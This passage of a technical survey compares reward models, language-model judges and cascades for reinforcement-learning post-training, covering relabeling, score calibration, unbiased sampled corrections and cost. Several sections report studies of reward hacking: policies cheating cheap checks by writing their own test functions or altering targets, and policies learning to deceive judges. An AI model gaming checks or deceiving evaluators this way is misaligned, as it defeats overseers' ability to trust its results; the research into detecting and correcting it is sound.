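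The best-known result from *ActiveUltraFeedback* is that one-sixth of the labels can be enough. That result is for policies trained directly on the preference pairs with DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 chosen at random. Relabeling uses the labels to train a reward model, and reward models needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of only one third. These reductions are in the labels a developer would need, since the judge in the experiments scored all the answers beforehand so that many selection rules could be compared.

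Answers from thirty different models also vary much more in quality than answers from a single policy. One policy's answers to the same prompt may all be about equally good, which leaves few large gaps in quality to select. A random sample is therefore a sensible starting point for relabeling, and a developer can test DeltaUCB against it with the same number of labels.

### Adapting the reward model without new labels

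*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that aims to keep the reward model up to date without calling a judge. R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal states, the lists of numbers the policy computes as it processes an answer. These states change as the policy learns, so they carry information about the shift that may be missing from the text alone.

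A small added network combines the internal states with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The score depends mainly on that representation at first, then gradually more on the internal states. After every policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group, treats the higher-scoring one as better, and trains the added network and the final scoring layer on that pair. Scores within a group tend to bunch together as the policy's answers become more alike, so a second term in the loss spreads them out. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the extra computation small.

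The table shows results with the RLOO optimizer. The first column is the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and the second is the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model at summarizing forum posts.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on labeled pairs, then frozen | 30.5% | 67.3% |
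| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M gave the best result on both tasks. In the run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward model's accuracy on labeled test pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6% without any new labels. The gain seems to come from the internal states, because when Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the AlpacaEval score fell to 25.4%, lower than with the frozen reward model.

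Training on its own rankings can also make a reward model worse. In the summarization test, updating only the scoring layer this way lowered the win rate by 8.4 points compared with freezing the reward model. If the model wrongly ranks an answer with an invented citation first, training on that ranking reinforces the mistake, whereas a judge's label could correct it. None of the baselines in the table received fresh labels from a judge, so the results do not show whether R2M can replace relabeling. The two could work together, with R2M following small changes between rounds of relabeling and the judge correcting errors that the reward model cannot find by itself.

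### How often to refresh

A budget of 40,960 labels could cover 5 refreshes of 8,192 labels, 20 of 2,048 or 80 of 512. Long intervals between refreshes give the policy more time to exploit a flaw in the reward model, while short ones add overhead and provide few new examples for each retraining. Pooling the new labels with old ones helps with the latter problem. The systems described here range from ONI's continuous updates to the 6,000-step rounds of Wolf and colleagues, but they differ in too many other ways to compare their intervals.

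A fixed number of updates is also a crude measure of staleness, since the policy may change quickly at one stage and slowly at another. The collapse that Wolf and colleagues observed depended on how far the policy had moved, so a developer could refresh the reward model whenever the KL divergence since the last refresh reaches a limit. Measuring this divergence requires no judge calls. The right limit will vary with the policy and reward model, so the value of 200 from their small models is not a general threshold.

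Another option is to measure staleness directly. Suppose the reward model agreed with the judge on 80% of fresh pairs after the last refresh. With a new sample of 200 pairs, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so a drop to 70% would be clear, but a drop to 77% could be chance. Checking 200 pairs every 10 updates would use 20,000 judge calls over the run, about half of the relabeling budget, but the labels can be added to the training set at the next refresh.

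### Using escalated verdicts as training data

A cascade already produces judge verdicts on the current policy's answers, so retraining on those verdicts requires no extra judge calls. In Xu and colleagues' run with the highest escalation rate, the judge compared about 21,400 pairs, more than three times the 6,766 they had used to train their reward model. Bradley-Terry training can use these verdicts directly, and a tie can count as half a win for each answer, as in ONI's ranking method.

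Retraining on these verdicts could also reduce later escalation, because similar pairs would no longer be unfamiliar to the reward model and might not need the judge. After each retraining, the developer has to recompute the uncertainty estimates and choose a new threshold, because the old one was chosen for the previous version of the reward model.

But escalated pairs are a biased sample, with too many unfamiliar answers and none of the pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong. If the developer retrains on them alone, the escalation rate may fall while those errors remain. Sending the judge a random 5% of the other pairs would add about 4,800 calls to Xu and colleagues' run, or 4% of all pairs. Giving each of these verdicts 20 times the weight of an escalated one would restore the original mix of pairs. Large weights make training noisier, so a developer may prefer a smaller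 weight or more random checks.

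## What goes wrong when two kinds of score enter one policy update?

Mixing the reward model's scores with the judge's in one update can distort the advantages even when each score is reasonable on its own. The judge's scores may affect the update far more than the reward model's, and the reward model's errors go uncorrected wherever the router does not call the judge.

### How one verdict can outweigh a group

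Xu and colleagues turn a verdict into a reward difference by treating it as a preference with probability 1 − ε, which under the Bradley-Terry formula is worth

$$\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

The difference of 2 in their experiments corresponds to an ε of about 0.12. An ε of 0.01 seems just as reasonable for a strong judge, but it gives a difference of ln 99, or about 4.6. In a group of four answers, each comparison has a weight of one third in an answer's advantage. If the reward model scored two answers equally, a verdict of 4.6 shifts each of their advantages by about 1.5.

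Suppose the reward model prefers answer A to each of B, C and D by 0.5 and rates those three equally. A's advantage is 0.5, and the others have −0.17 each. The router escalates only the comparison of A with B, and the judge also prefers A. With ε at 0.01, A's advantage rises to 1.87 and B's falls to −1.53, while C and D stay at −0.17. The update now pushes B down nine times as hard as C or D because the router escalated B's comparison with A, even though neither scorer rated B below C or D.

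Grades can cause an even worse error. Suppose the reward model scores four answers 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the judge gives the last one a poor grade of 4 out of 10. If the 4 replaces the 0.3, that answer's RLOO advantage becomes 4 − 0.83 = 3.17, by far the highest in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't help, because it shrinks all four advantages by the same factor and leaves them in the wrong order.

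### Putting the scores on one scale

Developers can choose ε to match how often the judge is right. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 88% of RM-Bench, which gives a difference of 2.0, the value that Xu and colleagues used. If a judge is right on only 75% of the pairs that a router escalates, the difference should be 1.1. The two scales will match only if the reward model's probabilities are also calibrated.

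*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a similar adjustment for a judge that returns probabilities. The method averages the probabilities over the order of the options to remove position bias, then calibrates the average by fitting two parameters on a small labeled set. The calibrated value is the reward during training.

Stretching the reward model's scores to match the judge's range can make the policy update noisier. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that when rewards vary little, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and scaling up the rewards amplifies that noise. Shrinking the differences between the judge's scores instead avoids this amplification.

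Another option is to keep only the direction of each comparison, so that every win counts as 1 and every loss as −1. In the example with A and B, the judge's agreement would then change nothing. But a near tie would count as much as a clear win. A compromise is to use win probabilities, with each comparison contributing 2P − 1, where P is the probability of a win. A reward-model difference of 0.5 then contributes 0.24 and a verdict with ε at 0.01 contributes 0.98, so the verdict counts four times as much instead of nine times.

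Having the judge score every answer in a group avoids mixing scales within that group, but requires four grades or six comparisons for every four answers. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so groups from both scorers then have advantages of similar size. RLOO does not, so a judged group with large score differences could still outweigh the other groups in the batch, and developers would need to match the average size of the differences across the two scorers.

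### Errors that never reach the judge

Putting both scores on a common scale does not correct the reward model's errors on samples that a fixed threshold keeps from the judge, and a larger batch or a longer run will not average those errors out. The policy could therefore drift toward answers that the reward model scores confidently but wrongly. For uncertainty routing with a judge, this is an argument, not a measured result, because Xu and colleagues did not track errors during training among the pairs left to the reward model.

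In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze a simpler case, in which a fixed checker gives a 1 to every correct answer and to some wrong answers, which they call hacks. They derive the condition under which hacks become a larger share of the accepted answers. In a toy policy with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter, the condition is that the hack is already more common than the correct answer. In a language model, answers share parameters, so training on correct answers can also make hacks more or less likely, and the hacks' share may or may not grow.

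Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor that uses only the checker's record can detect the problem, because the record would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. The same reasoning applies to the samples that a cascade keeps, so some information about them has to come from outside the reward model.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar risk in a system that trains on gains predicted by a model that takes little compute to run. Much as in relabeling, the system periodically runs some highly rated proposals and adds the real outcomes to that model's records.

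Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained small language models on programming problems using a cheap check that the models could cheat, for example by writing their own test function. The expensive check was a reliable test program. At the start, about a quarter of the answers were hacks, meaning they passed the cheap check by cheating. After 40 training steps without expensive checks, the share had risen to about 53%.

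In one run, the expensive check covered the eight groups in each batch with the fewest answers that passed the cheap check. A caught hack received the same reward as an ordinary failure. Hacks still made up 46% of answers at the end of training. In runs with this mild correction, the share of hacks in groups where at least 12 of 16 answers passed also rose from about half to over 80%. This selection rule tends to skip such groups, which fits the drift argument. But checking random groups also left hacks at 42%, so the selection rule cannot be the whole explanation. Hacks may also have become concentrated in these groups because more answers in each group pass the cheap check as hacks become more common.

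The same selection rule succeeded with a harsher correction. Li and colleagues set the reward for a caught hack as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass was above it. In a group where every passing answer is a hack, giving the hacks the ordinary failure reward makes all the rewards equal and every advantage zero. The harsher reward reverses the original advantages, so training discourages the hacks as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged them. Hacks fell to 0.04% of answers, so corrections in the checked groups evidently changed behavior in the unchecked groups too. A selective router can therefore reduce errors without catching every one.

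### Correcting a random sample of scores

A developer can remove the bias by checking samples at random and giving more weight to the corrections. Let c be the reward model's score, J the judge's score, and q the probability of a check. Z is 1 if the judge checks the answer and 0 if not. The corrected reward is

$$r = c + \frac{Z}{q}(J-c)$$

The average value of Z is q, so the average reward is c + (J − c) = J. The variance of Z is q(1 − q), which gives

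$$\text{Var}(r) = \frac{(J-c)^2}{q^2}\,q(1-q) = (J-c)^2\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Suppose the judge's score J is 1, the cheap model's score c is 0.6, and the judge checks an answer with probability q = 0.1. The reward is 0.6 when the judge does not check the answer and 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6 when it does. The average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1, which equals J, but the variance is 0.16 × 9 = 1.44, so the standard deviation is 1.2, larger than the correct reward.

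The method still gives much less noisy rewards than ignoring the reward model would. If unchecked answers received 0 and checked ones received J/q, the average would also be 1, but the variance would be 9. The reward model helps because it leaves a smaller gap for the judge to correct. The gap also depends on the reward model's scale. If the reward model added 3 to every score, c would be 3.6. The average reward would still be right, but the variance would rise to 61.

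"Unbiased" here means that the average equals the judge's score, including the judge's errors. One wrong verdict can greatly change a single update.

### Checking more often where disagreement is likely

The variance grows with the square of J − c, so extra checks are most useful where the reward model and the judge are likely to disagree. If every check costs the same, the best q is proportional to the typical size of the disagreement, measured as the square root of its expected square. *CREDO* (2026) derives a more general rule that also accounts for how much a sample affects the gradient and how much its check costs, and that includes a minimum probability of checking.

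Suppose the two scores differ by 0.1 on half the samples and by 1 on the other half, and the budget allows 10% of all samples to be checked. Checking both halves at the same rate gives an average variance of 4.5. Checking 1.8% of the first half and 18.2% of the second lowers the variance to 2.5 with the same number of calls.

An uncertainty router can use this method if it assigns each pair a probability of being judged instead of a fixed yes or no. It could send the judge every uncertain pair and a random 5% of the others, the same sample that would help retrain the reward model. For comparisons, c and J in the formula are reward differences. The 5% minimum keeps the average correct, but a rare correction can be very large. If the reward model prefers A by 0.5 and the judge gives −2, the corrected difference is 0.5 − 20 × 2.5 = −49.5. In a group of four, that lowers A's advantage by about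 17. Limiting such corrections reduces noise but makes the average wrong again.

### Why GRPO's normalization breaks the correction

Subtracting the group's average keeps the correction unbiased, because each advantage is then a weighted sum of rewards. Li and colleagues prove that the expected policy gradient is the same as if the judge had checked every answer. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on which answers the judge happens to check. The resulting advantage therefore generally differs, on average, from the one that full checking would give.

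Li and colleagues work through a group of eight answers in which four are hacks with a reward of 1.2 and four are failures with a reward of 0.2. Full checking would subtract 2 from each hack's reward, leaving −0.8. When each hack has only a 28% chance of being checked, the penalty is divided by 0.28, so a caught hack gets 1.2 − 2 ÷ 0.28 = −5.94. If one hack is caught, its normalized advantage is −2.42, but the three uncaught hacks each get 0.59 because the extreme reward makes them look better than average. Over all possible outcomes, a hack's average advantage is about 0.03, compared with 0.94 with no checks and −0.94 with full checking. The correction therefore removes nearly all of the push toward hacking but doesn't reverse it, as full checking would.

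Making the penalty larger cannot solve this, because in a group of eight no normalized advantage can fall below −2.47. One remedy is to leave out the division. Another is to check whole groups and correct the advantages after the division:

$$\hat A_i = A_i^{c} + \frac{Z}{q}\left(A_i^{J}-A_i^{c}\right)$$

The first term uses the reward model's scores for the group, and A<sup>J</sup> uses the judge's. Suppose the judge would score four answers 8, 5, 4 and 3, and the reward model gives the same scores except for a 7 on the last answer. That answer's GRPO advantage is 0.63 with the reward model and −1.07 with the judge. If q is 0.25, its corrected advantage is 0.63 in three cases out of four and −6.17 in the other, which averages −1.07. This version also solves the problem of different scales, because GRPO brings both sets of scores to the same spread before they are combined. Normalizing the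 corrected advantages again would bring back the bias.

The change in the policy's weights can be biased even when the gradient is unbiased, because gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers respond unevenly to large corrections.

### What unbiased corrections did in training

Li and colleagues compared these methods on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the policy can cheat by changing the target number. The table shows the last ten of 40 training steps in one run per method. Every run used the harsher reward for caught hacks.

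| Method | Hacks | Correct answers | Expensive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every answer that passed | 0.12% | 48.05% | 5,089 |
| Check groups with the fewest passes first | 0.08% | 43.24% | 1,403 |
| Check random groups, without reweighting | 50.12% | 40.39% | 2,368 |
| Corrected rewards, no division by standard deviation | 0.82% | 38.71% | 1,341 |
| Corrected rewards, with division | 19.06% | 42.54% | 1,832 |
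| Corrected group advantages, equal chance of a check | 2.19% | 39.77% | 1,429 |
| Corrected group advantages, more checks where few answers passed | 0.27% | 44.65% | 1,498 |

Dividing by the standard deviation weakened the corrected rewards, as the theory predicts, and left hacks at 19.06% instead of 0.82%. Random checks without reweighting failed altogether.

The unbiased methods reduced cheating but made the policy less accurate. On new problems, checking the groups with the fewest passes first beat corrected rewards by 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points across three runs, and beat corrected group advantages with an equal chance of a check by 8.0 to 11.5 points. Checking every passing answer, which the group correction matches on average, scored within about two points of the best method. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from noise and from how the method distributed its checks, although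 Li and colleagues could not identify which part of the noise was responsible.

Distributing the checks better recovered most of the loss. In one run, checking groups more often when they had few passes raised accuracy on new problems by 6.8 points, to within 1.2 points of the best result. Li and colleagues chose the checking probabilities using 5,250 extra labels, which the table does not count.

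Unbiased correction was more useful when few answers were checked. On the LeetCode programming problems, checking 10% of passing answers was not enough for the fewest-passes rule, which left hacks above 40% in two runs. The group correction reduced them to 0.82% in the one run that used it at this checking rate. A biased rule with low noise may therefore work better when many answers are checked, and an unbiased rule when each check has to represent many unchecked answers.

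Moya and colleagues propose another correction, which uses random checks to steer the policy away from hacks while leaving the cheap reward in place. The method reduced hacks and increased correctness in their language-model experiment. Li and colleagues found that the original method made the policy collapse within one step, so they tested an adapted version, which failed on Countdown-Code, where hacks reached 64.80%.

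All these experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters. Li and colleagues treat the expensive check as reliable and did not test one that makes errors. A language model judge will sometimes mark a good answer as bad, and a harsh penalty or a large reweighting would magnify that mistake.

### Control variates and prediction-powered inference

The corrected reward is an example of a control variate, a standard method for making an expensive estimate less noisy. The method takes an estimate from a small expensive sample and adjusts it using a cheap quantity that is correlated with the expensive one. The cheap quantity's average must be known or easy to estimate from a large sample.

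To estimate the judge's average score, the method takes the reward model's average over all answers and adds the average difference, judge minus reward model, on a random sample that both scored. Suppose the reward model gives 1,000 answers an average of 0.70. On 100 of them chosen at random, its average is 0.71 and the judge's is 0.62. The corrected average for all 1,000 is 0.70 + (0.62 − 0.71) = 0.61. Repeating this estimate during training would show whether the judge's average rises along with the reward model's.

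Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies it with people as the expensive scorer and a language model as the cheap one. With 30 human-labeled search queries, the standard error of a measure of search quality was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as having people label 48 queries instead of 30.

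The full formula includes a weight, λ, on the cheap scores:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(J_j-\lambda c_j\right)$$

The first sum covers all N samples and the second covers the n checked ones. With λ at 0, the estimate doesn't use the cheap scores, and with λ at 1, it uses them at full strength. If the cheap sample is very large and λ is set well, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two scorers. At a correlation of 0.5, n expensive checks are then as precise as 1.33n checks without the cheap scores. At 0.88, the correlation between the distilled reward model and the judge in the robot-video study, they would be as precise as 4.4n. In policy training, the relevant correlation is between the two scorers' contributions to the gradient, and that correlation may be lower.

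Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime*, warn against choosing the weight from the batch it will correct. The weight would then depend on the errors in that batch, which can introduce bias, so they calculate it from earlier batches. In place of a reward model's score, they used an approximate gradient that took little compute to predict, in ordinary language-model training. With nearly perfect predictions, 16 exact gradients were as useful as about 16 times that number without predictions. In one test, the average benefit fell to about sevenfold because the predictor used model weights up to several steps old. An outdated reward model would presumably become less useful as a control variate in the same way.

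Checking new episodes matters for the same reason. In simulations of agent evaluation, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) compared a correction based on an earlier labeled set with one based on a random 12% of the new episodes. The average error was 0.188 with 600 earlier labels and 0.077 with 4,800, but only about 0.02 with the random sample. The study does not give the number of new episodes, so the two corrections can't be compared by the total number of labels they used.

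*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) points out that simply mixing human and AI preference labels generally fails to remove the AI's bias and may even reinforce it. A debiased method has to measure the difference between the two kinds of label explicitly. *DeDPO* (2026) does this when training image generators on preferences. It outperformed training that used the AI labels without correction, and it matched or exceeded models trained entirely on human labels. But it used a form of DPO, so it never used the labels to compute a group's advantages.

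### An analogy from robot simulators

Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, tested control variates in reinforcement learning with two robot simulators instead of two scorers. One stood for an accurate environment where data is hard to collect, and the other for an inaccurate one where data is easy to collect. Each policy update used 100 steps from the accurate simulator and up to 100 times as many from the inaccurate one. To make the two simulators' results correlate, the algorithm started both from the same state and used the same random choices for the robot's actions.

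The simulators differed in gravity or friction. The method beat training on the expensive simulator alone in all eight settings where the differences were mild to moderate and the cheap data was neutral or helpful, with 20 runs per setting. When gravity or friction was five times as strong, the correlation dropped sharply and the benefit largely disappeared. On a third robot, where the cheap data tended to be harmful, the method had little effect when the differences were mild to moderate, while training only on the cheap data clearly did worse.

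The method can work even when the simulator's rewards are the exact opposite of the real ones. Because the weight can change sign, a strong negative correlation is as informative as an equally strong positive one. The same would hold for a reward model that was reliably wrong about some kind of answer, as long as the judge checked enough of those answers to reveal the pattern.

The robot result is only an analogy for a cascade, since it involved no language model or judge. Pairing the two sources is easier in a cascade because the reward model and the judge can read exactly the same text. But the robots improved because plentiful experience that was easy to collect helped stabilize learning from a small sample that was hard to collect. In a cascade, a language model still has to write every answer that the reward model scores.

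## Would a cheaper judge on every sample do as well?

Xu and colleagues did not compare their cascade with the simplest alternative, a single cheap judge that scores every sample. That design needs no reward model, uncertainty estimate or threshold, and it puts all scores on one scale. It can also cost less than a cascade that sends only a small share of samples to a frontier model, because language models differ so much in price.

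### Judges of many prices, compared after training

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the largest also on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions. Each question comes with a rubric, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. They trained with GRPO, sampling eight answers per question, for about 100 updates on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench.

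Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 for training. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then graded the trained policies. The main measure was the share of the available improvement that a judge captured:

(score with this judge − score before training) ÷ (best score with any tested judge − score before training)

The table compares two ways of choosing a judge for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with results averaged over the three graders. The first always uses Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google. The second uses the cheapest judge that agreed with the grader on at least 80% of criteria, usually GPT oss 20B. The mixed sets contain both hard and ordinary questions.

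| Test questions | Gemma 4 26B | Cheapest judge with 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, mixed | 99% | 46% |
| HealthBench, hard | 100% | 76% |
| PRBench finance, mixed | 94% | 95% |
| PRBench finance, hard | 95% | 95% |
| PRBench legal, mixed | 87% | 89% |
| PRBench legal, hard | 93% | 93% |
| Average | 95% | 82% |
| Saving in grading cost | 98.8% | 99.7% |

Grading with Gemma gave nearly all of the improvement at about 1% of the frontier models' cost. By comparison, the cascade that started with JEV saved about a quarter of GPT-6's fee on hard questions and nearly three quarters on easier ones. The option cheaper than Gemma did as well on PRBench but lost more than half of the improvement on the mixed HealthBench questions, so using it to save the remaining 1% was risky.

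These percentages measure improvement over the untrained policy, so they are not recovered fractions, which start from a policy trained with a reward model. On the same scale, training with Xu and colleagues' reward model and no judge calls gave 68% of their best cascade's improvement on Arena-Hard.

Most of the saving came from lower prices per token. On a sample of HealthBench tasks, grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Opus, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. Opus graded one criterion per call while the cheaper judges graded up to three, but Opus used only 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma. When Opus and Gemma used the same settings on another set of answers, Opus still cost 79 times as much.

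The experiment leaves some doubt about how far the result extends. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing how well the policies trained on it turned out, so a developer with a new task might have to train several policies to find an equally good judge. They trained no policy on a reference grader because that would have cost too much. A policy trained on Opus might have beaten all the others, in which case Gemma's share would be lower than 95%. The experiment also had no controlled repeats, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

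PRBench may also understate the differences between judges. With every judge, the policies' answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, which by the end cut off between 35% and 96% of them.

### Why agreement did not identify the best judge

Measuring how often judges agree with a frontier model on a fixed set of answers turned out to be only a rough guide for choosing among them. The table shows scores on the hard HealthBench questions for the judges that Plesner and colleagues used with all three policy sizes.

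| Training judge | Agreement with graders | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
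| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Very weak judges harmed the policies trained on them. LFM2 24B agreed with the graders barely more often than chance, and the smallest policy trained on it ended up writing answers about one token long. But Qwen3 8B had 77% agreement and still made policies of every size worse than before training, for reasons Plesner and colleagues could not establish. A more expensive judge did not guarantee a better policy either. Grok 4.20 cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B in the screening test, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on it scored 0.32, slightly below the 0.34 scored by the one trained on Gemma.

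Part of the explanation is that errors shared by a whole group cancel out in GRPO's advantages. If a judge wrongly credits all eight answers with a criterion worth 0.1, it makes eight errors, but the advantages don't change. An error on just one answer can do more harm. Agreement was still somewhat informative. When Plesner and colleagues left out the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores that the choice of judge could explain.

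*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on health questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120B agreed equally well with human experts, but the policy scored 48.9 when trained with the first as judge and 56.6 with the second. Beyond a certain size, larger judges barely helped. The policy scored 56.4 with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 56.6 with a 235-billion-parameter one.

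How good a judge has to be also depends on how hard the answers are to check. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, policies trained on one set of mathematics problems had average scores between 28.7 and 30.5, whichever checker supplied the rewards. A strong judge mattered much more on problems with complicated answers, where a rule-based program agreed with the correct labels 6% of the time and gpt-oss-120B 95%.

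A developer can also improve a cheap judge by giving it a frontier model's answer to consult. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that this made weaker judges substantially more accurate. The developer would need only one frontier answer per question. The HealthBench runs drew on 3,600 questions and produced 96,000 answers, so 3,600 expensive calls could help the cheap judge grade all 96,000 answers.

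Changing the training method may help too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) matched the results of a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter one by adding its regularization method, but this only reduced training time from 88 minutes to 84.

### What longer training does to cheap scorers

A hundred updates may be too few to expose a judge's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps. It used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce that judge's scores from 0 to 9. Some of these models wrote out their reasoning first, while the others gave a score immediately, so they were in effect distilled reward models.

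Every policy trained on an immediate score ended up severely over-optimized. Most reached the highest possible score from the model that trained them, while the reference judge rated them lower and lower. Increasing the scorer from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally raised the peak in the reference judge's ratings and delayed their decline, but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model and rubrics written by the reference judge also failed to prevent the decline.

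Liu and colleagues read the answers from policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judge instead of helping the user. These policies had seemed to do much better because their scores from the reference judge kept rising. The reference judge still rewarded the deceptive answers after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the deception. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred one such policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

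Agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers did not predict this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and the 14-billion-parameter immediate scorer scored 87.8. A reasoning judge that used 43 tokens on average led to more severe over-optimization than one that used 982.

These findings are a problem for both designs. A cascade leaves most samples to a one-pass reward model, the type of scorer that failed in all of these experiments. The cascade would work only if escalation or relabeling stopped the decline, and Liu and colleagues tested neither. A cheap reasoning judge on every sample avoids the one-pass scorer, but the policy may learn to produce answers that this judge overrates. The expensive judge may overrate the same answers, in which case escalating them would not help.

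The findings also weaken the case for Gemma. Liu and colleagues' policies began to improve rapidly, apparently by exploiting the judge, only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, and Plesner and colleagues ran far fewer. Grading with three frontier models reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the result with GPT-4.1 shows that one deception can work on several judges. Plesner and colleagues did not test for such a deception. Liu and colleagues discovered theirs by reading a sample of the answers, which takes little effort in either design.

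### The full cost of a hybrid

The earlier formula for a cascade's cost covers only scoring. A developer also has to train the reward model, estimate its uncertainty, wait for slow verdicts and maintain a more complicated system.

Training the reward model can cost more than using a cheap judge for a whole run. Liu and colleagues trained their scorers on about 164,000 labeled examples, and one pass through the data took about ten hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that pass would cost about $160, not counting the labels. Gemma 4 26B could grade all 96,000 answers in a HealthBench run for about $43 at the measured rate. A developer who already has a suitable reward model avoids the training cost, and a smaller dataset reduces it. Xu and colleagues, for example, used only 6,766 pairs.

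The uncertainty estimate adds little to the cost, although Xu and colleagues did not measure its overhead separately. Calls to the expensive judge are usually the largest expense. Sending 10% of 96,000 answers to Opus would cost about $1,279, which is 30 times the cost of grading all of them with Gemma.

The engineering work is harder to express in dollars. Someone has to operate two scoring systems, put their scores on one scale, monitor the threshold and decide what happens when a call fails. Plesner and colleagues could not complete some runs because of unstable services and grading costs. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models that simulate an agent's environment, an answer gets a reward of 0 if the judge returns no valid score. In a cascade, that rule would penalize answers merely because the reward model was unsure of them, so the reward model's own score would be a better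 fallback.

### Waiting for the slowest verdict

A slow judge delays training less if it can start scoring while the policy is still writing other answers. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* estimates the time per update as

update time = max(writing time, scoring time) + time to adjust the policy

In its set-up, generating samples took 40 seconds, scoring them took 60 and updating the policy took 15. The three steps take 115 seconds in sequence, or 75 if generation and scoring overlap. A lighter judge that needs 18 seconds cuts the overlapped total to 55, but the policy trained with it scored 7.5 points lower.

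The choice of judge can also greatly affect training time. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the time per update with that of rule-based rewards. One judge added 79.9% when it ran in sequence and 43.5% when judging overlapped with writing responses. A faster judge with the same overlap added only 7.7%.

A cascade makes fewer calls, but the update still has to wait for the last one. Suppose 1% of calls are very slow. The probability that a batch with n calls contains at least one of them is

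$$1 - 0.99^n$$

Xu and colleagues' batches had 1,536 pairs, so at least one slow call would be practically certain if the judge compared them all. The probability would still be 94% at their highest escalation rate, about 280 calls per batch, and 64% at their lowest, about 100 calls. The cascade would therefore cut calls by more than 80%, but most of the long waits would remain. A time limit would help by letting the system use the reward model's score whenever a verdict was late, but the late verdicts would often concern the hardest pairs, where the judge is most needed.

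Fewer calls also save little money if the developer reserves hardware for the judge. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that training systems often set aside a fixed share of their processors for the judge, such as 25%. A processor reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge used about 23% of its computing capacity on average. In *StageBreaker* (2026), which covers training on video, moving the scoring to separate processors slowed training by 20% to 29%, partly because processors sat idle. A judge that receives only a tenth of the samples would leave reserved processors idle for even longer. *RollPacker* avoids this waste by running the judge and the policy on the same processors. A developer who pays for each call does not have the problem.

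### When a hybrid costs less than a cheap judge

A hybrid is cheaper than a cheap judge on every sample if its escalation rate is below

$$e^* = \frac{c_{\text{cheap}} - c_{\text{RM}} - F/N}{c_{\text{exp}}}$$

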